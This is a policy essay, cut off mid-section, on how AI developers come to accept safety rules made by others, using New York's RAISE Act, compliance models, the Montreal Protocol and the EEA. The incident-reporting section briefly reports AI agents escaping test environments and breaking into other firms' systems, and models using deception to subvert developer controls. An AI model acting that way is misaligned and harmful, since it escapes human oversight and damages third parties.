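# Binding AI developers to safety rules they have no part in making

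## What it means to follow safety rules made by others

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often bind companies and countries that had no vote on them. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are headquartered in San Francisco, but both must register with New York by that date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From then on, they will have 72 hours to tell a New York state office about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. California's lawmakers, whom San Francisco's voters help elect, set a 15-day deadline for similar reports, but those voters had no part in electing the New York lawmakers who set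 the shorter one.

The New York deadline can apply to companies based outside the state. The Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains its final text. Companies based elsewhere therefore have to work out whether their models reach the state, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises.

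### Rule-makers, rule-takers and the hold between them

A rule-maker is the actor or body that decides the content of a rule and when it changes. Here that means the New York legislature, together with the governor and the state office that administers the Act. A rule-taker must follow the rule without having a vote on its content. OpenAI and Anthropic are rule-takers in this case. They are also frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. (The Act draws the line at models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.)

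The rule-maker needs a lever, which is something it controls and the rule-taker needs, such as a market, chips, a licence or protection. New York's lever is access to customers and operations in the state. A lever's strength depends on the rule-taker's outside option, which is what it would have left if it refused the rules and lost access to what the rule-maker controls. For OpenAI, refusing would mean withdrawing its models from New York and giving up its business there. A developer with no customers or operations in the state could ignore the Act without losing anything.

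The fines add little pressure to comply. The largest, $3 million for a repeat violation, is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Operating without the required disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. If the big developers comply, it will probably be more because they want to keep selling in New York and stay on good terms with its officials than because of the penalties.

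Restricting access to chips would put stronger pressure on developers to comply. In January 2025 the US government issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a tiered system of export licences with caps on the computing power each company and country could acquire. The government withdrew the rule that May, before anyone could learn how foreign buyers would respond. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) nonetheless treats the rule as a sign that officials were willing to make market access conditional on compliance they could verify.

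Rules also change after a rule-taker has accepted them. Static adoption binds the rule-taker only to the rules in force when it signed up, while dynamic adoption also binds it to later changes, whose content nobody knows yet. The RAISE Act is dynamic for anyone who stays in the market. The state office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as what developers must disclose after an incident, and developers will have no vote on those either. Changes can also come from outside New York. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". When a standards committee revises its text, a developer in San Francisco may have to revise the framework it publishes for New York.

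### How much say a rule-taker has

Say means any influence on a rule's content. It comes in degrees, and "no vote" covers several of them.

- No notice: a cloud company rewrites its terms of use overnight, and customers discover the new terms when they next log in.
- Notice: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which gave developers nine months to prepare.
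- Consultation: in June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law and invited comments by email before introducing it, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts.
- Observer seat: Norwegian experts sit on committees that prepare European Union laws which Norway will later adopt through the European Economic Area, but they cast no votes there.
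- Vote: a member state of the European Union votes on those same laws, and can lose.
- Veto: Hochul could have refused to sign the original RAISE bill, and she approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Hochul got the text changed without having to use her veto, which shows that a veto can let its holder shape a rule as well as block it.

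A rule-taker can have more influence than its formal place on this scale suggests, because companies without a vote still lobby. Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors, boasted in the governor's press release, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that supporters had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". A sponsor has good reason to describe the outcome as a victory, and the release does not show how much the companies influenced the final text.

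More importantly, the Act lets companies write some of the rules they must follow. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and faces fines if it departs from what it wrote. It can also propose its own timetable for reporting the risks of models it uses internally, instead of reporting every three months, though the state office has to agree. So a company can have no say in whether it must set a danger threshold but a great deal of control over where the threshold lies. Assessing how much say a company has requires looking at each layer of the rule separately.

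### States, developers and dependent organisations

The rule-takers in AI governance are of three kinds, and they have different grounds for wanting a say.

A state can be a rule-taker if it is outside the group of states that writes the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the wealthy industrialised members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. Most international commitments on AI are non-binding, so those hundred states are mostly bystanders for now. They would become rule-takers if the insiders' principles became conditions for trade or for access to chips. Their claim to a say rests on the people they represent, who will live with the effects of AI wherever developers build it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a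 Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues on these grounds that the United Nations should be at the centre of the system, since the risks cross borders and no nation can remain unaffected. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and China has an obvious interest in a forum that the G7 does not run, but the argument about cross-border harm holds up regardless.

A developer can likewise find itself outside the body that drafts a standard. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with rivals on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). An outside developer would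 mainly complain about unfair competition, because the three companies could write a standard that suits their own methods and budgets and leaves rivals to pay for adapting. This complaint sounds stronger from an uninvited start-up than from a large company that prefers not to take part.

Organisations that depend on an AI supplier also follow rules made by others, because they must accept the supplier's terms. They include hospitals that buy an AI service and downstream developers, which are companies that build on a model trained by someone else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), found that 15 of them refer to safety frameworks such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. This is only a loose measure of dependence, since the count includes companies that cite their own framework as well as those that cite their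 supplier's.

Signing a contract is weaker evidence of consent when an organisation has few other suppliers to choose from. A dependent organisation may be in this position, so its claim to a say may be stronger than it looks, even though it agreed to its contract and can, in principle, change supplier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, raises the concern that so many organisations rely on a few very large providers that a failure of governance could spread through many AI systems at once.

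### What a frontier safety rule requires

Most of these rules require some combination of testing before release, outside audits, incident reports, security for model weights, and limits on training.

Testing means looking for dangerous abilities before the public can use a model. New York's definition of catastrophic risk suggests what testers look for. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A large developer must assess its models against thresholds it chooses, apply safeguards, and publish a summary no later than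 the release. The Act sets no pass mark, but releasing a model that fails would break the law if the developer's own framework rules out doing so.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. On this point, New York requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risk and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois, whose law also starts in 2027, adds independent audits of compliance. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would go further still. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes licensed auditors who would visit every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, backed by penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress has not passed the draft, which Obernolte and Trahan have since split into separate bills. *11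 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of these had reached the House floor. After the November elections changed control of Congress, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the direction of federal AI policy as still unclear and said the states might move faster.

New York requires developers to report incidents to a state office within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These deadlines are of limited use if the definition of an incident is narrow or if developers do not know what their own systems have done. The European Union, whose AI Act also binds foreign developers, has had the second problem. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com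 IA* (2026) quotes the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen on cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. She said her officials had received reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. New York's definition may be too narrow. If agents escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, injuring no one and causing less than $1 billion in damage, New York's Act would require a report only if the model had used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

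Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so rules on weight security are meant to prevent theft and tampering by outsiders and staff. New York requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

Limits on training would apply earliest, before a dangerous model exists. New York has no such limits. It requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before developing a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Chesterman considers the central gap in global governance to be the lack of agreed red lines, particularly for AI that could escape human control. So far, caps on training appear mainly in treaty proposals.

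### Why leave the rule-taker out?

According to theories that ground authority in consent, people can fairly object to a rule they never agreed to and had no chance to shape. A hundred states belong to no major AI initiative, and they could make that objection with some force.

It can also be deliberate. An expert argument in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that developers stand to earn enormous profits from very powerful AI, while the rest of society would bear most of the harm if it went wrong, so each developer has reason to rush and to spend too little on safety. If that is right, letting developers vote on safety rules gives a vote to the people with the strongest motive to weaken them. Chesterman adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. When companies do help draft the rules, the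 rules tend to give them leeway. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the European Union relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its AI Act's general requirements into concrete duties, that industry has a substantial role in shaping both, and that both leave providers considerable discretion over how to comply.

Keeping frontier developers out of rule-making is difficult because they have much of the expertise that effective rules need, as Chesterman concedes. Consultation is the usual compromise. It lets the rule-maker collect what the companies know without giving them a vote, but it also gives them a chance to mislead the rule-maker.

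An excluded party's claim to a say in the rules depends largely on whether it would cause the harm or suffer it. A frontier developer that wants a vote on its own reporting deadline has a weak case, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. A state with no frontier developers and no say in the rules has a much stronger one. Downstream developers fall in between, because a supplier's careless rules can hurt them and their own careless products can hurt others.

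Whatever the reason for leaving the rule-taker out, three questions remain. Why does it accept rules it did not write? Does it comply with them, including when nobody is checking and after the rules have changed? Does the rule-maker have legitimacy, meaning a right to rule as distinct from the power to secure obedience? The answer to one question may not settle the others. New York can fine OpenAI, and OpenAI may well file every report on time, but that would not settle whether a company in San Francisco owes New York its obedience.

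## Why an outsider accepts the rules and keeps them

A developer that follows rules it did not write first decides whether to accept them, in return for a market, chips or a licence, and then decides every year whether to comply. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an international agreement has to get countries both to join and to comply, and that this is easy only when the agreement requires very little. Almost every country has joined the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and compliance with it is perfect because it does not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some countries to cut emissions. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target.

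### A model of joining and complying

Suppose a developer sells in several markets, including the rule-maker's, and earns V a year from all of them together. Following the rule-maker's rules costs it c a year. If it refuses, it loses the rule-maker's market and earns only O, its outside option. It accepts the rules if

V − c ≥ O

The difference, V − c − O, is the developer's surplus, meaning what it gains each year by being in rather than out.

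Once in, the developer can save c by cheating, for instance by skipping safety tests it claims to have run. The rule-maker catches a cheat with probability p. The developer then pays a fine, F, and loses access for a year, which costs it that year's surplus, L. It complies if the expected punishment is at least as large as the saving:

p(F + L) ≥ c, where L = V − c − O

Suppose V = 100, O = 70 and F = 40, in millions of dollars, and compliance costs 15. The developer accepts the rules, because it earns 85 by accepting and 70 by refusing. It then complies if p is at least 15/55, or about 0.27, which means the rule-maker has to catch slightly more than one violation in four.

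If the cost of compliance doubles to 30, the developer earns 70 whether it accepts or refuses, so it only just accepts. Losing access would then cost it nothing, so the fine is the only deterrent, and p has to be at least 30/40, or 0.75.

Stricter rules therefore weaken compliance by raising the amount a developer saves by cheating and shrinking the surplus it would lose if it were caught. With these numbers, the condition for compliance is p ≥ c/(70 − c). A rule-maker that catches half of all cheats gets compliance only while the rules cost less than about 23, although the developer will accept rules that cost up to 30. If the rules cost between 23 and 30, the developer signs and then cheats, which a rule-maker that measures success by counting signatories would miss.

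Fines matter more than they may seem to. Without a fine, the developer in the first example would comply only if it were certain to lose access if it cheated, because its surplus of 15 equals the 15 it saves by cheating. New York's fines are so small that its rules will deter a big developer from cheating only if the developer believes it could really lose the New York market.

### What the numbers leave out

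In the model, exclusion is automatic, but shutting out a supplier also hurts the rule-maker's own citizens and firms. Barrett warns that, partly for this reason, trade restrictions strong enough to change behaviour may not be credible. They can be credible when the punisher picks its targets well. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

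The model also limits exclusion to one year. If it lasted three, the loss in the first example would rise from 15 to 45, and p could fall to 15/85, or about 0.18. A longer exclusion would change nothing in the second example, where the developer loses nothing by being excluded, and it would do little to deter any developer that barely wants to be in.

The acceptance condition applies only to a developer that means to comply. One that means to cheat can ignore the cost of compliance. It earns 100 minus the expected fine if it signs and 70 if it refuses, so it gains by signing whenever p is below 0.75, however strict the rules are. Wide acceptance of very demanding rules can therefore be a sign that some developers plan to cheat.

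In practice, c is not fixed either, because a rule-taker that the rule-maker badly needs can bargain over a rule even without a vote on it. When the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, the other countries needed Canada and Japan more, and both made joining conditional on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Barrett describes this as higher participation in exchange for a weaker agreement.

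The last omission is the developer's motive. A careful developer would run many safety tests even without the rules, so c should include only the additional tests the rules require. Some developers may also keep a rule because they consider it fair, even when they would gain by breaking it.

### How a group can lower the outside option

So far O has been fixed, but the rule-maker can sometimes change it. The 70 that the developer earns by refusing comes from countries without such rules. Suppose several of those countries join the rule-maker and open their markets only to developers that accept the same rules. A developer that refuses now loses those markets as well, and O falls to 40.

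| Yearly cost of compliance | Surplus when O = 70 | Lowest p for compliance | Surplus when O = 40 | Lowest p for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.27 | 45 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.43 |
| 45 | refuses | – | 15 | 0.82 |

If the rules cost 45, the developer would have refused them before the group formed and earned 70. Now it accepts them and earns 55, because refusing would leave it with 40. Nobody forced it to sign, but it is 15 worse off than if the group had never formed.

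The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls this "go-it-alone power". He argues that members can join an arrangement voluntarily and still be much worse off than they were before it existed. They stay because those who benefit from it would carry on without them. Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada and the United States had already opened their markets to each other in 1989, so staying out of NAFTA would have left Mexico competing with Canadian firms that had better access to American buyers. Joining could have been Mexico's best choice even if it would have preferred that the other two had never made a deal.

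Gruber's argument shows only that an outsider that joins may end up worse off than it was before the group formed. Whether it did is harder to establish than the fact that it signed, because its position inside the group has to be compared with its earlier one. The argument also applies only to groups that can do without the outsider. If the members' own plans would fail unless the outsider joined, it can hold out for better terms.

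Group size matters because each new member leaves those still outside worse off. Suppose O starts at 70 and falls by 5 with every country that joins. A developer facing rules that cost 45 still refuses after two countries have joined, since O is then 60 and accepting would bring in 55. It accepts once a third joins. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) study this kind of tipping point among countries. Members of the agreements they model provide something that benefits everyone, such as lower emissions, and put tariffs on countries that do not. Every outsider does better by joining once membership passes the tipping point, but members do better by leaving when it is below that point. If outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, staying out is more likely to be the best choice for every country, however many others join.

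Barrett and Dannenberg also ran the game with people in a laboratory. In some groups a single player could impose the link between trade and the public good on everyone. In others the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Players who could act alone tried the link more often but more often failed to get everyone to cooperate. The groups that needed a majority did better overall. This suggests that countries hoping to bind outsiders should recruit enough members before excluding anyone, though players in a laboratory have far less at stake than governments do.

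### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The best-known real case is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989 that phases out chemicals which destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronic parts. Under the treaty's *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), each member had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The version that countries first adopted, also published by UNEP, required members to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. Members also had to determine whether they could do the same for products made with the chemicals but not containing them, which included many electronic goods.

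A non-member could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade bans if it followed the rules, submitted data, and a meeting of the members found it in full compliance. It would then be keeping to a schedule it had no vote on. Joining brought the same trade access and a vote as well, so nearly every country joined. Montreal is therefore good evidence on whether trade restrictions bring outsiders in, but much weaker evidence on how long outsiders will put up with having no vote.

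South Korea is the clearest example of trade pressure bringing a country into a treaty. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a report by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. Its factories supplied 36% of its consumption in 1989 and 52% in 1990. The first estimates of Korea's adaptation costs were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets, and Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

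A year later the members dropped the idea of restricting products made with CFCs. Their technical experts had found that CFCs used as solvents in making electronics left no detectable trace. So if Korea gave way because of the threat to its electronics, it gave way to a restriction that customs officers could not have enforced.

India and China were in a much stronger position. Together they had nearly 40% of the world's people, and growing demand for refrigerators there could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere, so the group needed them to join. Both countries said they would do so only if they received adequate financial help. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Few developing countries had joined before that meeting, with Mexico the main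 exception. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had a total of about 120 million people.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the trade limits from the other reasons countries joined, which included the fund, technical help, public concern about the ozone layer and a ten-year grace period for developing countries. In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, the economist Ulrich Wagner studied the effect using the dates on which countries ratified the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. That fits the tipping-point account, although the estimate depends on a model of how governments decide. Duncan Brack, who wrote on trade and the Protocol, found that negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the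 limits. Some believed it was to gain more members, while others believed it was to stop factories from moving to non-members.

The OECD's interpretation is probably the best available. The fund brought in the countries large enough to hold out, and the trade limits then gave almost everyone else a reason to follow. With the trade limits alone, two very large countries might have stayed out.

The trade restrictions got countries to join but did much less to make them comply. In 1997 the members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a required licensing system. When members such as Russia and Latvia missed their targets, the usual response was to recommend more aid. Meanwhile smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year.

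### Dependence, exit and voice

Korea depended on the members' markets more than the members depended on Korea, and with China it was closer to the reverse. *The External Control of Organizations* (Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, 1978) builds a general theory on this kind of difference. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) treats the book as the defining statement of "resource dependence". In this theory, other organisations have power over a firm to the extent that they control resources it cannot do without.

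Pfeffer and Salancik list conditions that make an organisation more likely to yield to an outside demand:

- It knows about the demand, is able to meet it, and wants to survive.
- It gets an important resource from whoever makes the demand, and has no other source.
- It controls nothing that the other side needs equally badly.
- The other side can see whether it has obeyed.
- Obeying does not conflict with the demands of others on whom it depends.
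- It has no control over what the demand is or how the other side words it.

Some of these are already in the model. The importance of the resource and the lack of other sources determine the gap between V and O, visibility determines p, and the ability to meet the demand affects c. The others explain cases the model would predict wrongly. A government whose own offices run on a developer's models would find it hard to shut that developer out, even if the developer's outside option were small. A developer caught between a state law and a conflicting foreign one may break one of them even though it values both markets.

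The condition about control over the demand is most directly relevant to those who have no say in the rules. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that an organisation able to shape a demand will get it changed instead of giving in to it, so one without a say is more likely to obey. This argument about power leaves open whether people who lack a say also become more willing to cheat.

*Resource Dependence Theory Part II*, a set of lecture notes, lists alternatives to obeying a demand: an organisation can avoid the demand, avoid depending on a particular provider, or buy the provider outright. The notes add that, other things being equal, an organisation will choose the response that constrains it least. A downstream developer might, for example, build its product to run on either of two suppliers' models, which costs more from the start but leaves the developer less exposed if one supplier changes its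 terms.

The economist Albert Hirschman looked at the same situation from the dissatisfied party's side. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he distinguished leaving an organisation (exit) from staying and trying to change it (voice). People who can leave easily may not bother to complain, but complaints carry more weight from someone who could leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had moved their freight to the road, and public money meant the railway could afford to lose them.

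A rule-taker's voice consists of lobbying, responding to consultations and complaining in public. How much anyone listens depends partly on the value of the rule-taker's outside option, O. When O is 70 and the rules cost 30, a developer's threat to leave is believable, and the rule-maker has good reason to listen. When O is 40, the rule-maker can ignore the threat. A group that lowers O therefore makes it harder for the developer to leave and also harder for it to be heard.

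### When the terms change after signing

The Montreal Protocol shows how much rules can change under dynamic adoption. In 1987 the members agreed that developed countries would halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. Five years later they changed this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Tighter limits on a chemical already in the treaty bind every member six months after adoption. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. A member that does not ratify counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical, so members face trade pressure to ratify each time the treaty adds a chemical.

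Montreal's members at least had a vote, and in practice they tightened the limits by consensus. A rule-taker without a vote also faces what economists call hold-up. Once it has made investments that pay off only inside the arrangement, the other side can demand worse terms, because leaving would now mean losing the return on those investments.

In the model, a developer earns 100 before compliance costs. It accepts rules that cost 15 because the remaining 85 is more than the 70 it would earn by refusing. Over the next few years, it moves staff and computing capacity from other markets to the rule-maker's. It still earns 100 in total, but it would now earn only 50 if it left. The rule-maker can then raise the cost of compliance to 45 and the developer will stay, since 55 is better than 50, even though it would be earning 70 if it had never signed.

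The rule-maker may regret this too. With a surplus of only 5, the developer complies only if it is certain that the rule-maker would catch it cheating, because 45/(40 + 5) = 1, so the rule-maker has kept a member that will probably cheat. A developer that foresees this may also refuse the original terms, even though they would have suited both sides at a cost of 15.

McLaren (1994) works out the same problem for countries in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*. The title refers to Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge who campaigned against the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States. Supporters pointed out that Canada could cancel the agreement on six months' notice. Bowker replied that the clause "works both ways". Once Canadian firms had refitted their factories and retrained workers to serve American buyers, the United States could threaten to cancel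 unless Canada made concessions.

McLaren's model has a large country, a small country and two periods. In the first period, workers choose an industry and cannot switch afterwards. In the second, the two governments either fight a trade war or negotiate. If workers in the small country expect negotiations, they move into export industries, which leaves their government with a lot to lose if the talks fail. When the two economies are similar enough, or when imports are a poor substitute for exports, the small country ends up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, and worse off even than if it had not traded at all.

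This happens because each worker ignores the effect of his or her choice on the country's bargaining power. A single developer makes its own investment decisions, so it is more likely to see the trap and hold back. A country of many separate firms faces the problem as McLaren describes it. His proof also assumes a very simple economy, and he concedes that investments tied to one trading partner are hard to measure. A reply, *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, finds that the small country can still do better than under no trade if it specialises only partly in exports. It then gives up some of the gains from trade in return for a better bargaining position.

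### Promises that limit hold-up

A rule-maker that wants outsiders to invest under its rules can give up some of its freedom to squeeze them.

A rule-maker can encourage outsiders to accept its rules by promising that its own members or firms will follow the same ones. Those who vote for a tighter rule then bear its burden too. But the rule-maker can no longer spare its own industry, which may make it slower to act against a real danger. The promise gives a foreign developer very little protection if the rule-maker has no frontier developers of its own, because nobody with a vote bears the burden. Identical rules can also burden some parties far more than others, which is one reason the Montreal Protocol's members gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

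Notice periods give a rule-taker time to adapt, object or leave, but the rule-maker has to keep the old rule for longer. The Montreal Protocol's six-month notice period mattered little because scientists expected the ozone layer to take decades to recover. Waiting that long could do far more harm if a rule-maker had just found a dangerous ability in a new AI model. The rule-maker could keep the right to act at once in an emergency, but rule-takers would then worry about what it would count as one.

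Under arbitration, an independent panel decides whether a rule-taker broke a rule, or whether the rule-maker demanded more than it was entitled to. A rule-maker that agrees to this may lose cases and will no longer have the final word on what its own rules mean. It also has to wait for a ruling before it can respond to a violation. Barrett thinks the United States probably imposed its steel tariffs in the first place because the WTO takes so long to permit a response to a violation.

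Capping penalties stops a rule-maker from using fines to take whatever a trapped developer has left, but lower fines require better detection. If F falls from 40 to 20 in the first example, the lowest p that secures compliance rises from 0.27 to 0.43, and the rule-maker needs more inspectors. If compliance costs 30, the same cap makes cheating profitable even when the rule-maker catches every cheat, because the surplus is zero and the fine of 20 is less than the 30 saved.

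Exit rights let a rule-taker leave, or refuse a particular change, on terms fixed in advance. Under the European Economic Area agreement, for instance, Norway can refuse a new European Union law, but it risks losing part of its access to the single market. Such rights give the rule-taker's complaints some force. The drawback for the rule-maker is that developers can threaten to leave in order to weaken a rule that protects other people. Bowker's point suggests making the right one-sided, or requiring much longer notice from the stronger party. Even then, the right to leave is worth only what the rule-taker could earn elsewhere, so a developer that wants to be able to use it has to keep up its business in other markets while the rule-maker's terms are still good.

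## The European Economic Area: adopting new rules without a vote

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have been subject to dynamic adoption since the mid-1990s. The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement gives their firms and citizens access to the European Union's (EU) single market. In return, they adopt that market's laws, existing and new, without a vote on any of them. The three countries also belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose fourth member, Switzerland, voted to stay out of the EEA in 1992.

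A new EU act applies in the three countries only after both sides agree to add it to the Agreement's annexes, which list the EU acts in force across the area. The three countries can formally refuse any act, but they have almost never done so.

### How an EU law reaches Norway

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with personal data, has been through every stage.

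The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in January 2012. Under Article 99 of the Agreement, the Commission has to seek advice from experts in the EFTA states as it does from experts in member states. It also has to send the EFTA states its proposals, and either side can ask to discuss a proposal in the EEA Joint Committee, where the EU and the three countries meet. Articles 100 and 101 let the three countries' experts take part in committees that help the Commission with more detailed rules. This right to be heard during drafting, which ends before the vote, is called decision-shaping. The three countries can also send written comments. In the six months to May 2026, they commented on subjects including medicines, vehicle safety and a proposed space law, according to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2026).

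The EU then decides alone. Article 97 leaves each side free to change its own laws, as long as it informs the other and does not discriminate. The EU's governments and Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it began to apply in the member states on 25 May 2018.

The Joint Committee can then amend the annexes under Article 98. Article 93 requires agreement between the EU on one side and the three countries, "speaking with one voice", on the other. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, can therefore hold up a law for Norway and Iceland as well. The committee can adjust a law to fit the EEA's institutions, but it does not renegotiate what the EU's members agreed. It added the GDPR to the annexes on 6 July 2018.

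Some decisions also need domestic approval, so Article 103 lets a government accept a law on condition that its parliament consents. Norway's parliament, the Storting, had consented to the GDPR decision before the committee met, and the decision took effect on 20 July, becoming binding under Article 104. Norway's Personal Data Act makes the regulation Norwegian law and adds some national provisions.

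A delay of eight weeks is unusually short. In December 2019 the EU adopted a regulation revising the powers of its financial supervisors. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated February 2026, contains the draft decision to add the regulation to the EEA Agreement. The member states' position on that draft appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) in March, and the Joint Committee made its decision that spring, more than six years after the EU passed the law.

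The GDPR also shows that a country can sometimes have a great deal of influence over how a rule is enforced without having had a vote on the rule itself. Norway could not vote on the GDPR in 2016. Its data protection authority sits on the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, but cannot vote there either. In July 2023 the authority temporarily banned Meta, which owns Facebook, from targeting advertisements at people in Norway based on their behaviour without their consent. It then asked the Board for an urgent decision, and in October the Board ordered a ban covering all thirty EEA countries.

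### Why the area has two sets of supervisors

The Commission and the EU's Court of Justice enforce EU law in the member states. For Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, Article 108 of the EEA Agreement provides for an EFTA Surveillance Authority and an EFTA Court. If Norway fails to apply a law properly, the Authority sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, after which it can take Norway to the EFTA Court. The EFTA Court can declare that Norway has broken the Agreement but, unlike the EU's Court of Justice, cannot impose a fine. The EFTA Court also advises national courts on what EEA law means.

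The negotiators originally planned a joint court. In December 1991 the EU's court rejected this plan because a court that included judges from outside the EU could end up determining what EU law meant. The EFTA countries also wanted separate bodies, because they did not want to answer to a Commission and a court in which they had no members. Norway's constitution makes such an arrangement difficult, since Section 115 lets three-quarters of the Storting hand powers to an international organisation only if Norway belongs to it or is joining it. The result was the "two-pillar" design, in which each side polices itself under matching rules.

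That design worked well while EU bodies mostly gave advice and national authorities made the decisions. It became harder to maintain after the financial crisis, when the EU created agencies that could give binding orders to firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), for instance, supervises credit rating agencies directly. Norway could not easily accept orders from an agency it did not belong to, and the EU did not want supervisors in the three countries to reach different decisions.

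Under a legal text from the Council of the EU, the EFTA Surveillance Authority takes the place of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in decisions about firms in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. ESMA still drafts these decisions, and the firms can appeal to the EFTA Court. Under another financial regulation, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris (2025), the European Central Bank helps the Surveillance Authority write its opinions. The two must aim for a common position, and if they fail to reach one, the Bank can send a dissent to the EEA Joint Committee.

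The Surveillance Authority, which the three countries appoint, signs the decision, and a court they also appoint can review it. This protects a firm that wants to appeal, but it does much less to increase the countries' influence, because the Authority has neither the staff nor much reason to rewrite an expert agency's draft.

The same arrangement led to a constitutional dispute over energy regulation in Norway. In 2018 Norway's parliament approved a package that had the Surveillance Authority issue decisions based on drafts from the EU's energy agency. The campaign group No to the EU sued, arguing that approval required a three-quarters majority. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in October 2023 that a simple majority was enough, because the powers transferred were limited. Data protection does not follow the two-pillar design, because the EU Data Protection Board's binding decisions go straight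 to the Norwegian data protection authority.

### What happens if one of them refuses

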